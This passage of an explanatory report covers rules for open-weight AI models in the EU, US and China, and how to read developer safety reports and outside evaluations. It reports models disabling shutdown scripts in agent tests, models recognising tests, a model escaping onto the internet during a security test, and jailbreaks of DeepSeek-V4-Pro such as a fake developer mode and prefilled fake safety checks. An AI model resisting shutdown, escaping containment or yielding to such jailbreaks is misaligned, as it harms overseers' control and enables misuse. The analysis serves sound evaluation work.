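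Hosting a model that someone else uploads does not make a repository its provider. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires the repository to let people report illegal content and to explain its removals, and the repository can become liable if it knowingly leaves such content up. These rules apply more clearly to an image generator's illegal output than to weights that might help someone make a pathogen, because possessing or sharing those weights is not generally a crime. A company that builds the model into a product has duties for the product, while the developer keeps its duties for the model.

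### American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. Its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to use, modify or copy, so the law applies to published weights as well as to an API. The developer must publish a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions by the time of release. A company with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments for each model.

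SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. It requires large companies to describe how they secure unreleased weights, but allows them to release others. After release, developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, though developers of open weights will often learn of an incident from the news. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

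SB 53 excludes risks from information that is already public in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a large model that others can adapt to many tasks). A developer can therefore cite a textbook, but not a rival's weights, to show that its model adds no risk. The law sets no level of danger at which a company must withhold a model, so each large company chooses its own and then has to keep to it.

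The best Chinese open-weight models, which are among the models that worry American officials most, appear to fall below SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, though several may exceed the EU's threshold. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese training runs used roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations and that no released Chinese model had passed 10²⁶ by 20 October 2026.

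New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's approach but gives large developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and fines rise to $3 million for repeated violations. Illinois has its own measure, SB 315. Complying with California's law doesn't guarantee compliance in the other two states, so a developer has to check each state's definitions and deadlines before releasing a model.

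President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that aims to limit state AI laws. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court and tied some federal funding to states' policies. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so developers still have to comply with state laws unless a court or Congress intervenes.

### The federal review that leaves out open weights

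The federal government runs a voluntary programme that tests models before deployment. In August 2026 the administration told developers it would not test open-weight models, according to two people cited in The Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*. The decision followed the industry campaign against restrictions on open models.

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, thinks the campaign went too far. He opposes a blanket ban on open models but wants the government to test them and ban any that fail. His best example is Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of that model's successor, and MacCarthy sees no reason to exempt the successor from the same tests because its weights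 would be open.

Opponents of reviewing open-weight models before release argue that users can remove the safeguards a review would examine. MacCarthy replies that people can defeat closed models' safeguards too. That is true, but it misses the bigger difference, which is that a closed model's provider can respond afterwards. A better reply is that reviewers can test the weights with the safeguards removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If the government is going to review any models before release, it has more reason to include open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw them.

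MacCarthy argues that even foreign attackers who ignored a ban would still need somewhere to get the weights or run them, and that American law reaches Hugging Face and the large cloud companies. A ban would have the same limits as the platforms' own controls and could not reach servers abroad, so he also wants an agreement with China.

Congress has not made the review compulsory. In September, Trump and leading AI companies signed an accord on internal risk controls and outside audits, which he called "morally binding" while rejecting new federal rules, according to ASPI's *Trump backs AI self-policing as Australia moves to mandate incident reports* (2026). In May 2025, the Commerce Department stopped enforcing an older rule that would have controlled exports of the most powerful closed models' weights, and it formally rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Commerce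 Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

### Chinese rules on services and risk

China's main AI regulation, the Interim Measures of 2023, applies to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. Özcan and colleagues note that it covers both open and closed models but deals mostly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights. A company whose service could influence public opinion has to pass a security assessment and file details with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. These duties apply to the company offering the service, so a Chinese firm that builds a chatbot on downloaded weights must meet them, while a developer that only publishes weights has far fewer.

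The technical committee TC260, which writes many of China's AI standards, has gone further in its advice. Its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025 with the national computer emergency centre, responds to the spread of open-source models and adds the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to the risks it covers. It also proposes a way to grade risks, which the regulators of each industry would adapt. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) stresses that the framework is not binding but could preview future standards and perhaps regulations.

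### Will Beijing restrict open releases?

In July 2026 Chinese officials discussed limits on overseas access to the country's best models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). A proposal followed on 16 October. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that companies would need a licence to export the weights, source code or architecture of a model that meets any one of three conditions:

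- its training used at least 10²⁶ operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten in certain capabilities at the time of export.

The second condition, on parameter count, matters most for now. ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models above 2 trillion parameters, including Kimi K3. Many large models use only a small part of their network at a time, which keeps their training compute low. For example, training a model with 2 trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active, on 30 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. The model would need a Chinese export licence but fall below the compute threshold for the EU's presumption. ChinaTalk points out that a developer could deliberately stay just under 2 trillion parameters.

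The draft is lenient toward open releases. It does not cover models that are already public, and a company that wants to publish a restricted model could get an automatic licence, which China's Commerce Ministry says would come almost as soon as the company files. Technologies on the prohibited list, such as AI that writes malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, are not eligible for this licence. Companies need no licence to sell access through an API, which gives them a small reason not to publish their weights.

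The consultation closed on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the controls as a proposal on 3 December. One part has been in force since 16 October and requires exporters to register before they transfer a listed technology or license it for use abroad. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal gives licensing a model's weights as an example. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered and then completed open-source releases, according to a state-media account quoted in etnet's *玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026).

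Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, doubts that fear of dissidents would make Beijing stricter, because the state already monitors the platforms dissidents would need. A cyberattack or a demonstration that a model can help make a pathogen seems a likelier trigger. Even then, officials could require safer training instead of ending open releases. They may also feel they have time, since American laboratories are about six months ahead and will probably encounter new dangers first.

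The October draft fits Webster's earlier argument well. The government has set up a checkpoint but currently lets most open releases through. Thorbecke similarly concludes in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is showing it can stop the flow of models, but isn't stopping it. If officials later want to hold back a particular model, they could remove it from the automatic procedure instead of writing a new law.

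### A worked example: publishing first and complying later

Suppose a company outside Europe trains a model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations and posts the weights on Hugging Face under a permissive licence without telling EU regulators. Because Europeans can download the model, the company has probably put it on the EU market. It could have avoided this by explicitly excluding the EU. Under the guidelines described in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, a European firm that built the model into a product despite that exclusion would then have taken over the provider's duties.

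The model was trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, so its permissive licence does not exempt the company from any obligations. A month later, the company's lawyers ask what they can still fix.

| Duty | Can the company meet it after publishing? |
|---|---|
| Report serious incidents | Yes, if it hears of them |
| Keep documents current and answer the Commission's questions | Yes |
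| Write the technical documentation, publish the data summary, appoint an EU representative | Yes, but late |
| Notify the Commission | Only late; the deadline probably passed before training ended |
| Respect copyright | In part; it can adopt a policy but can't undo past copying |
| Test the model as an attacker would | It can run the tests, but they can't change the decision to publish |
| Reduce systemic risks | Only in its own API and in later versions |
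| Protect the weights from theft | No |

A late document is a breach but does little lasting damage. Late testing is worse because if the company finds in the second month that fine-tuning turns the model into a capable virology assistant, it can only warn the AI Office, ask Hugging Face to remove the files and fix the next version.

The Commission might struggle to collect a fine from a company with no European office. It has more leverage over the company's European sales and the platforms and cloud services that offer the model in Europe. The company should notify the AI Office at once, include any evidence that its model is an exception, and hold back further versions until it has tested them.

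## Reading a developer's safety report

Regulators can demand a developer's test results, but most other people, such as a hospital choosing a model or a security team deciding whether to run one, have only what the developer publishes. The place to start is the model card, which Zhang describes as the main way developers disclose a model's capabilities, limitations, safety tests and safeguards. Some developers also publish a paper or a blog post. Few readers can repeat the tests, but they can check what the developer tested, which models it used for comparison, and whether any result would have stopped the release.

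### How few releases had suitable tests

Most open-weight models come without tests designed for open weights. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, argues that existing evaluation practices suit closed models and miss risks specific to open ones. It proposes four "proportional evaluation" approaches, PE1 to PE4, and reviews how developers evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 to April 2026. Most families fulfilled none of the four approaches, and only one fulfilled them all.

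The count measures how rare suitable evaluation is, not how dangerous the models are, and it gives a modest model family the same weight as one near the frontier. Outside reviewers also can't credit a company for tests it doesn't publish. DeepSeek was reportedly testing its models for frontier risks in 2025 without publishing the results, so outsiders could not distinguish it from a developer that had tested nothing. The difference hardly matters to someone deciding whether to use a model, because they can't rely on results they can't see.

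Tse and colleagues write that most evaluations still fail to compare a model systematically with existing tools and closed models. When Casper and colleagues surveyed frontier open-weight models, they found that only gpt-oss had been tested with adversarial fine-tuning before release. Thinking Machines has since reported a similar study of its Inkling models, though it does not claim that they are at the frontier.

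### What the Future of Life Institute's grades measure

Grades are quicker to compare than counts but harder to interpret. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades nine companies in six areas. The area closest to release testing is Risk Assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities, the effort put into elicitation, human uplift trials, independent review of the company's tests, outside testing before deployment, and rewards for people who report vulnerabilities. The table shows six of the companies that have released weights.

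| Company | Risk Assessment | Overall grade | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | C+ | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.AI | F | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D- | No |
| DeepSeek | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F | F | No |

Seven experts graded each company on public documents and survey answers, and the institute averaged their grades. Each expert could weight the evidence differently, and the individual grades are confidential. A reader therefore can't tell from an F alone whether a company ran no tests, ran poor ones or failed to disclose good ones. Z.AI answered the survey and still received an F, so the low grades can't all be due to companies not answering it.

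The grades apply to companies and their flagship models, not to particular releases. OpenAI's C+ is based largely on its work with closed models, so it is a poor guide to gpt-oss. The nine graded companies do not include Moonshot or Thinking Machines. The evidence ends on 3 June 2026. At that point the institute criticised DeepSeek and Z.AI for having no published safety framework. DeepSeek published one in December, and Z.AI helped write a general framework for open-weight developers in November. Neither document should raise a Risk Assessment grade by itself, because that area covers tests a company has carried out, not promises.

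The overall grade is less useful for judging a release because it covers matters such as whistleblowing, military contracts and whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence. It also includes an indicator on protecting safeguards from fine-tuning. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025), from the previous edition, recorded that Meta had fully released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick without tamper-resistant safeguards. Companies that kept their weights private got the entry "Frontier model weights protected". An open-weight developer could test very carefully and still compare badly on this indicator.

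### The Inkling assessment

Thinking Machines described its tests of Inkling and Inkling-Small in a post on its website. The post covers more kinds of testing than most developers of open-weight models report, so it is a good example of how much readers can learn from a careful summary and what they still need to find elsewhere.

| Part of the assessment | What Thinking Machines discloses in the post | What a reader still needs |
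|---|---|---|
| Internal tests of dangerous skills | It tested knowledge of weapons and hacking, and whether the models could apply it in realistic settings | Names of the tests, scores and margins of error |
| Internal tests of general misuse | It tried direct requests for harmful content and tasks in which the models used tools | How often the models complied |
| Internal tests with images and sound | It paired harmful prompts with harmless look-alikes, in 17 languages and in text, image and audio | Results by language and type of input |
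| Outside testing | Scale AI tested general misuse, Handshake AI conversations with vulnerable users, FAR.AI weapons and cyber skills, and Apollo Research loss of control | Their access, time, number of attempts and own reports |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | It trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, then repeated the tests of dangerous skills | Training data, computing power and tools |
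| Comparison | All results were in line with existing open-weight models | Which models, and whether they still had their refusals |
| Decision | Release was not likely to add material risk | What would have counted as material |

When a safety report leaves out details, the model card is the next place to look for them. Without those details, a reader can follow the company's reasoning but can't check it.

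The scores matter most, because "in line with other open-weight models" could describe quite different results. Suppose two models each have a true score of 50% on a 100-question test. If their errors are independent, chance alone could often separate their measured scores by up to

1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.14,

or 14 percentage points. A developer could honestly call two models comparable when one was really 10 points better. With 1,000 questions the margin shrinks to about 4 points, and comparing the models' answers question by question usually narrows it further. A reader who has the scores and the number of questions can do this calculation. A reader who has only the word "comparable" can't.

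Thinking Machines does not name the models it used for comparison either. Its key claim is that models at least as strong in these areas can already be downloaded, but readers need the models' names to check it. If those models still refused dangerous requests during the tests, the comparison does not show how dangerous the whole group is without refusals, and OpenAI's comparison for gpt-oss had the same limitation.

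### How hard the testers tried

The fine-tuning study was an improvement on testing only the released models. Thinking Machines says the study was meant to elicit worst-case capabilities, but the method it describes could not achieve that. Training a model to comply lets evaluators measure what it can already do, but not what an attacker could add with the further training that Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss.

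For biology, the missing information about tools may matter more than the missing training, given how much a web browser helped gpt-oss. If the helpful-only versions of Inkling had no browser, the tests could have missed much of the help an attacker would get.

The company also concludes that these versions "did not provide new uplift" on weapons and cyber tasks. The post describes no trial with human participants, so the finding is best read as a claim that the models scored no higher on tests than existing open-weight models.

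The work of the four outside organisations is harder to judge because the post combines their results in one sentence. It reports that they found either no capabilities that would meaningfully increase risk or, "where relevant", no safeguards meaningfully weaker than those of existing open-weight models. The first finding would be valuable from FAR.AI, which checked whether the model helps with weapons and cyberattacks, but the second is weak reassurance about an open-weight model, since users can remove the safeguards.

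To interpret a report that testers found no problem, readers also need to know how many times the testers tried. Suppose a team made 100 independent attempts at a dangerous task and failed every time. The model's true success rate could still be about 3% per attempt, because a model with that rate would fail all 100 attempts in about one of every 20 such tests. At that rate, an attacker who also made 100 attempts would have a probability of 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%, of succeeding at least once.

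Tse and colleagues argue that auditors of an open-weight model need access to its weights and internal computation. Thinking Machines gave the four organisations "early access" but does not say whether this included the weights. If they could only send requests to the model, they could not have tried most of the changes that someone who downloads it can make.

A well-known outside organisation named in a safety report may have done less than readers assume. METR reviewed the method OpenAI used to fine-tune gpt-oss, working at first from an early draft with preliminary results. The experiments covered two of the three categories of dangerous capability in OpenAI's policy, and METR did not attempt an overall assessment of the model. METR published its own account of these limits. The Future of Life Institute has one indicator for independent review of a company's tests and another for testing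 by outsiders. METR's work on gpt-oss belongs under the first, while the work of the four organisations that examined Inkling belongs under the second.

A low score can also mislead. According to Tse and colleagues, frontier models increasingly recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them, so a model may do better or worse in a test than in real use. Apollo Research checked whether Inkling was aware of being tested, but Thinking Machines does not report Apollo's findings on this separately.

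### From the results to the decision

Thinking Machines rightly asks whether Inkling would make existing harmful skills easier to use, but its answer is not entirely convincing. The company concludes that Inkling does not meaningfully broaden access because comparable or stronger models can already be downloaded. That follows only if those models are equally convenient for the same task. A novice could photograph a failed experiment and ask Inkling what went wrong, which would be impossible with the text-only gpt-oss. The multimodal tests covered harmful content, but the post mentions no test of this kind of practical help.

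Thinking Machines also does not state what increase in risk it would have considered material to its decision, or whether it set that threshold before seeing the results. Inkling may have been so far below any sensible threshold that the exact one made no difference. The threshold will matter for later models, which Thinking Machines acknowledges will be closer to the frontier.

A good report can also end without a clear answer. Zhang describes how Anthropic, after extensive tests of its closed model Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, could not confidently rule out that the model might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic added that ruling out the next level of capability might soon be difficult or impossible. Readers learn more when a developer identifies the potential attacker and admits its doubt than when it gives a general assurance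 that a model is safe.

Judging by its post, Thinking Machines looked for the right dangers, and its conclusion is plausible for models that were not leading the field. Outsiders cannot check how strong the tests were.

### Which model the report describes

A safety report applies to the version the developer tested. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that a derivative of a model that passed testing may itself fail, and that nobody has to evaluate the derivative before people use it. Each generation of derivatives differs more from the tested original.

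Honest users can also end up running a different version of a model from the one the developer tested. A company might read the developer's model card and then download a compressed copy from someone else because it runs on cheaper hardware. The card's results for dangerous knowledge will probably still be roughly right, since compression aims to preserve ability, but its results for refusals may not be. The company should find out which version the developer tested and repeat at least the refusal tests on the copy it plans to use.

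Comparison models also become outdated quickly, and a developer may have chosen its baselines months before publication. A reader should therefore check the date of the comparison as well as the date of the report.

### Why developers publish so little

Safety reports often lack detail partly because most developers can't afford a thorough simulated attack. *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (Mougán, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluations should provide meaningful information about risk without imposing an excessive burden. On that principle, a small developer could remove its model's refusals and run a few existing tests, while a company near the frontier would have to do much more. But cost doesn't justify withholding the results of tests a developer has already run. Thinking Machines could have added a table of scores to its finished assessment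 at almost no expense.

Some details of biological tests are dangerous to publish, and publishing the questions can spoil a test for later models, but developers don't have to withhold everything. OpenAI published scores and named its comparison models for gpt-oss without giving attackers the altered weights, and other developers could do the same.

Competition probably discourages disclosure too. A developer that reports a high score on a weapons test risks alarming headlines that a rival can avoid by publishing nothing. A published threshold can also embarrass a company that later wants to release a model exceeding it. Public grades slightly encourage disclosure, since a company that discloses no tests is unlikely to get a good grade. But a detailed account like the one for Inkling still gives critics far more material than a blank model card does.

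Finally, few developers have to publish much. California's disclosure law appears not to cover the leading Chinese open-weight models, and reports under the EU's Code of Practice go to the AI Office rather than to the people choosing a model. MacCarthy describes the voluntary federal review in the United States as secretive, so the public may learn little even from the tests it runs. Özcan and colleagues want standards that set clear thresholds for open release. Such standards would make developers' reports easier to compare if they also required developers to publish the score, the baseline and the effort behind each test.

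## Why outside evaluators reach different results

Outside evaluators' results often seem to conflict. In 2026, two of them tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.AI released in June. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, found that the model refused none of its tasks in hacking and dual-use biology (biology with both peaceful and harmful uses). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, found that it refused most of CAISI's malicious hacking requests. Both findings are probably correct, because the teams had different access to the model and gave it different tasks.

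### Two tests of GLM-5.2

SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 through Z.AI's API and placed it a few months behind two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, in hacking and biology, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it. The article doesn't give the number of tasks, so readers can't calculate a margin of error for GLM-5.2's refusal rate.

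Refusals also make the models harder to compare. If an evaluator counts refused tasks as failures, a model that refuses often looks less capable than it is. If the evaluator drops them, the score covers only the tasks that seemed harmless enough to attempt, which may be easier. SaferAI's result is therefore better evidence of how the two services handle hacking requests than of which model is better at hacking.

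CAISI could fill this hole because it had access that few outsiders get. For its capability tests, it used versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models without the filters that normally surround them. It downloaded GLM-5.2's weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports refusals separately, for two kinds of hacking task:

- CAISI sent 30 single requests with an openly malicious purpose, such as sabotage or evading a defence. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks.
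- CAISI also set 10 tasks from ExploitBench, a public benchmark. The model receives a vulnerable version of the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, along with the patch that repairs it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. GLM-5.2 never refused, although each task could run to 300 turns.

SaferAI's tasks were presumably closer to the second kind. An attacker who leaves out the motive can apparently get GLM-5.2 to help with work it would decline if asked more bluntly, so an evaluator can raise or lower the refusal rate by changing the wording.

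Results also depend on which models an evaluator uses for comparison. In biology, GLM-5.2 answered more of CAISI's sensitive questions than the American models did, but fewer than the other Chinese models. Z.AI and a critic could therefore truthfully give opposite descriptions of how cautious the model is, if Z.AI compared it with its Chinese rivals and the critic compared it with the American models.

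### What refusals say about downloadable weights

A refusal rate measured through an API shows how easily an ordinary user can get harmful help from that service at that time. The provider can change the result by adding a filter. A high rate is only weak evidence that the weights are hard to misuse, because people can run them without the filters or the refusals.

A low refusal rate is more informative than a high one. Filters can add refusals but not remove them, so if GLM-5.2 refused nothing through Z.AI's API, the published weights should also refuse nothing on a private machine, provided Z.AI serves the version it published. An attacker would then not need to modify the model to get help with tasks like SaferAI's. The refusal rate doesn't show whether that help is useful or how much fine-tuning would improve it.

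Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), of the research organisation FAR.AI, showed in *Security Stress Test* that a high refusal rate can collapse quickly. They asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism through DeepSeek's official API, and the model refused every direct request. They then tried three attacks that needed no expertise in machine learning.

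| Attack | What the attacker does | Attacker's time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak | Pretends to switch on a developer test mode without restrictions | 15 minutes | 100% |
| Authority manipulation | Invents a user with special authorisation | 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| Response prefill | Writes the start of the model's answer, including a fake safety check that approves the request | 150 minutes | 99.6% |

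An evaluator who had stopped after the direct requests would have given DeepSeek-V4-Pro a perfect score. Struppek and colleagues don't state how many prompts they used, though 99.6% is consistent with one failure in 250 attempts. They checked that the model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding while jailbroken, which matters because some jailbreaks make answers worse. When CAISI used its best jailbreak for hacking requests on GLM-5.2, the answers tended to contain less relevant detail.

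People who hold the weights don't need these tricks, so FAR.AI's result matters more to honest companies that build products on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and rely on its refusals to prevent misuse by their customers. The public jailbreak had circulated on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and worked unchanged on V4-Pro. DeepSeek can block it on its own service, but it will keep working on downloaded copies unless the companies running them add a filter.

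### How much 50 prompts can prove

Cisco's test of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 is a useful lesson in sample size. The company tried to jailbreak the model with 50 prompts drawn from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and succeeded with all 50. To find the lowest true success rate compatible with that result at the usual 95% level, solve

*p*⁵⁰ = 0.025, which gives *p* ≈ 0.93.

Cisco's attack on R1 succeeded on all 50 prompts, which gives a 95% interval of about 93% to 100% for the success rate. Fifty prompts were enough to show that R1's safeguards were very weak against this attack because the result was so lopsided. If the attack had succeeded 25 times, the interval would have run from about 36% to 64%, which is too wide to be much use. CAISI found no refusals in 10 exploit tasks, but that result is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 31%.

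The interval covers only the chance variation from drawing prompts from that set. Different requests or a different method can produce very different results. In Stanford University's HELM Safety benchmark, where 1 is the safest possible score, R1 scored 0.47 on HarmBench and 0.98 on SimpleSafetyTests, according to figures collected by the Future of Life Institute (2025). Grok-4, a closed model, scored lower than R1 on HarmBench, at 0.40.

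Cisco's test also does not measure R1's capability. A model that gave wrong instructions for making a weapon would fail the test just as badly as one that gave correct instructions. CAISI's test of biology safeguards has the same limit. It measures whether a model answers and in how much detail, but not whether the answer is accurate.

### The shutdown tests

A single instruction can affect results just as much. In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety organisation, ran 34 evaluations of how DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 behaves as an agent. Fangcun AI used DeepSeek's public API and received no funding, free computing or special access from the company, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*.

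One evaluation had the model solve mathematics problems in a simulated Linux computer. Partway through, the model received a warning that starting the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. With only the warning, it disabled the script in 39% of runs. When Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2.56%, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Sztuczna inteligencja sabotowała mechanizm wyłączania. Niepokojące wyniki badań*.

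A rate of 2.56% corresponds to one run in 39, or two in 78, and so on. Even with only 39 runs under each instruction, the difference would be far too large to explain by chance. The next table compares this test with Concordia AI's November test of a larger DeepSeek model and with Palisade Research's 2025 test of closed models, described in TechRepublic's *These AI Models From OpenAI Defy Shutdown Commands, Sabotage Scripts*.

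| Evaluator | Model | Conditions | Runs in which the model interfered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palisade Research | OpenAI o3 | Told to allow shutdown | 7 of 100 |
| Palisade Research | OpenAI codex-mini | Told to allow shutdown | 12 of 100 |
| Fangcun AI | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 | Warning only | 39% |
| Fangcun AI | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 | Told to allow shutdown | 2.56% |
| Concordia AI | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | No guardrails | 40% |
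| Concordia AI | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | DeepSeek's guardrails on | 12% |

Under the same kind of instruction, the DeepSeek model's rate was lower than o3's, though the samples are too small and the set-ups too different to rank the two models. Comparing Fangcun's 39% with o3's 7% would make the DeepSeek model seem much harder to switch off, but those figures come from different kinds of instruction. The similar figures of 39% and 40% are also a poor comparison, because they come from different models in different tests.

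The models' awareness of being tested may also distort all these results. *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 80% of the runs without guardrails in Concordia's test showed signs of this awareness. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai found that several leading Chinese and Western models could recognise safety tests, according to dnoticias.pt's *Modelo de inteligência artificial da DeepSeek resistiu a tentativas de desativação* (2026). A model that detects a test might behave better, or it might treat the shutdown script as part of a puzzle. Concordia regards its result as an early warning rather than a direct guide to behaviour in real use, which seems right.

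How much the safeguards changed the result matters for open weights. A company running Fangcun's test model can probably avoid most of the problem by adding one sentence to its instructions, but once the weights are released, nobody can make every user add it.

### Choosing the tasks and the tools

The choice of tasks can change the results of a capability evaluation as much as those of a safety evaluation. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 level with frontier American models on one benchmark and far behind them on another.

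| Benchmark | What the model does | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Solves advanced school mathematics problems | 98.6% | 97.1% | 100% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairs faults in published software | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% |
| PortBench | Rewrites a program in another language | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% |
| CTF-Archive | Solves hard capture-the-flag challenges | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% |
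| ExploitBench | Builds exploits for a browser engine | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% |

GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by about 6 points on SWE-Bench Verified but by 36 on PortBench. SWE-Bench Verified is public, so its problems can end up in training data, while CAISI wrote PortBench and has not published it. This difference led to a disagreement between CAISI and Z.AI. Z.AI had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, and CAISI replied that the model scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on an uncontaminated test CAISI had created.

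Long tasks expose other weaknesses. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.2 on two sets of long hacking tasks. It solved none of them, though it often completed the early stages. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* still places the model's overall hacking ability near that of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, but finds it less reliable. GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, beat two leading American models at finding known vulnerabilities but trailed them at exploiting those vulnerabilities, according to Z.AI's own figures, reported in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A developer that published only one of those scores could make the model seem ahead of the frontier or behind it.

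A model's score can also depend on the prompts and tools it is tested with. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on mathematics without a prompt that Z.AI recommended. In a test by the security company Graphistry, GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 challenges, while Claude Opus with Graphistry's own tools solved 35, according to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*. Those tools may account for some of the gap, but chance may too, because there were only 59 challenges.

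CAISI's use of the American models' filters fits the questions it was asking. It switched the filters off to measure capability, since they can hide what a model can do, and switched them on again to measure safeguards, since it wanted to know what the public can get from the model. A critic could still reasonably object that this showed the American models at their most capable in one set of tests and their safest in the other, and could suspect that CAISI, an American government body assessing foreign competitors, intended that result.

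The objection is stronger if someone uses the capability scores to judge marginal risk. Attackers can't buy GPT-5.5 without its filters, so they might get more help from GLM-5.2, even though it is the weaker model. Using an unfiltered GPT-5.5 as the baseline would therefore set the baseline too high, as OpenAI's use of a helpful-only o3 may have done for gpt-oss.

### How far open models lag behind

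The same choices affect estimates of how many months open models trail closed ones. Published figures range from 4 to 10.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open and closed models on a general index | 4 months on average |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with earlier closed models, on hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models, on hacking | 6 to 7 months |
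| CAISI, on DeepSeek V4 | Best Chinese and American models | About 8 months |
| Analysis of 17 benchmarks, 2026 | Open and closed models on public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| The same analysis | Open and closed models on private tests | 8 to 10 months |

The range in the UK institute's estimate comes mainly from differences in task length. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* first tested specific skills with 70 short tasks, giving each model five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. The institute then used simulated networks, one of which requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over 10 runs on that network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The institute considers the network results weaker evidence because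 it has few such networks and can't tell whether a model gets stuck because it lacks hacking skill or because it can't sustain a long plan.

The analysis of 17 benchmarks sets a series of scores for each benchmark, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measures the time from when a closed model first reaches each score to when an open model does. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, so each score that o1-preview reached first and R1 matched gives a lag of 4.3 months. About 110 such measurements produced the two ranges in the table.

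Open models' lag is four months longer on private tests than on public ones, which suggests that their developers train more heavily on public questions or similar tasks. This probably does not explain the whole difference. Evaluators often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep private questions away from developers, and faults in those companies' set-ups can lower the scores. The private tests also covered different skills, and included all three of the benchmarks classed as reasoning.

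CAISI's eight months measures something else, the lead of American models over Chinese ones. CAISI combines many benchmarks by giving each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and assuming that

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

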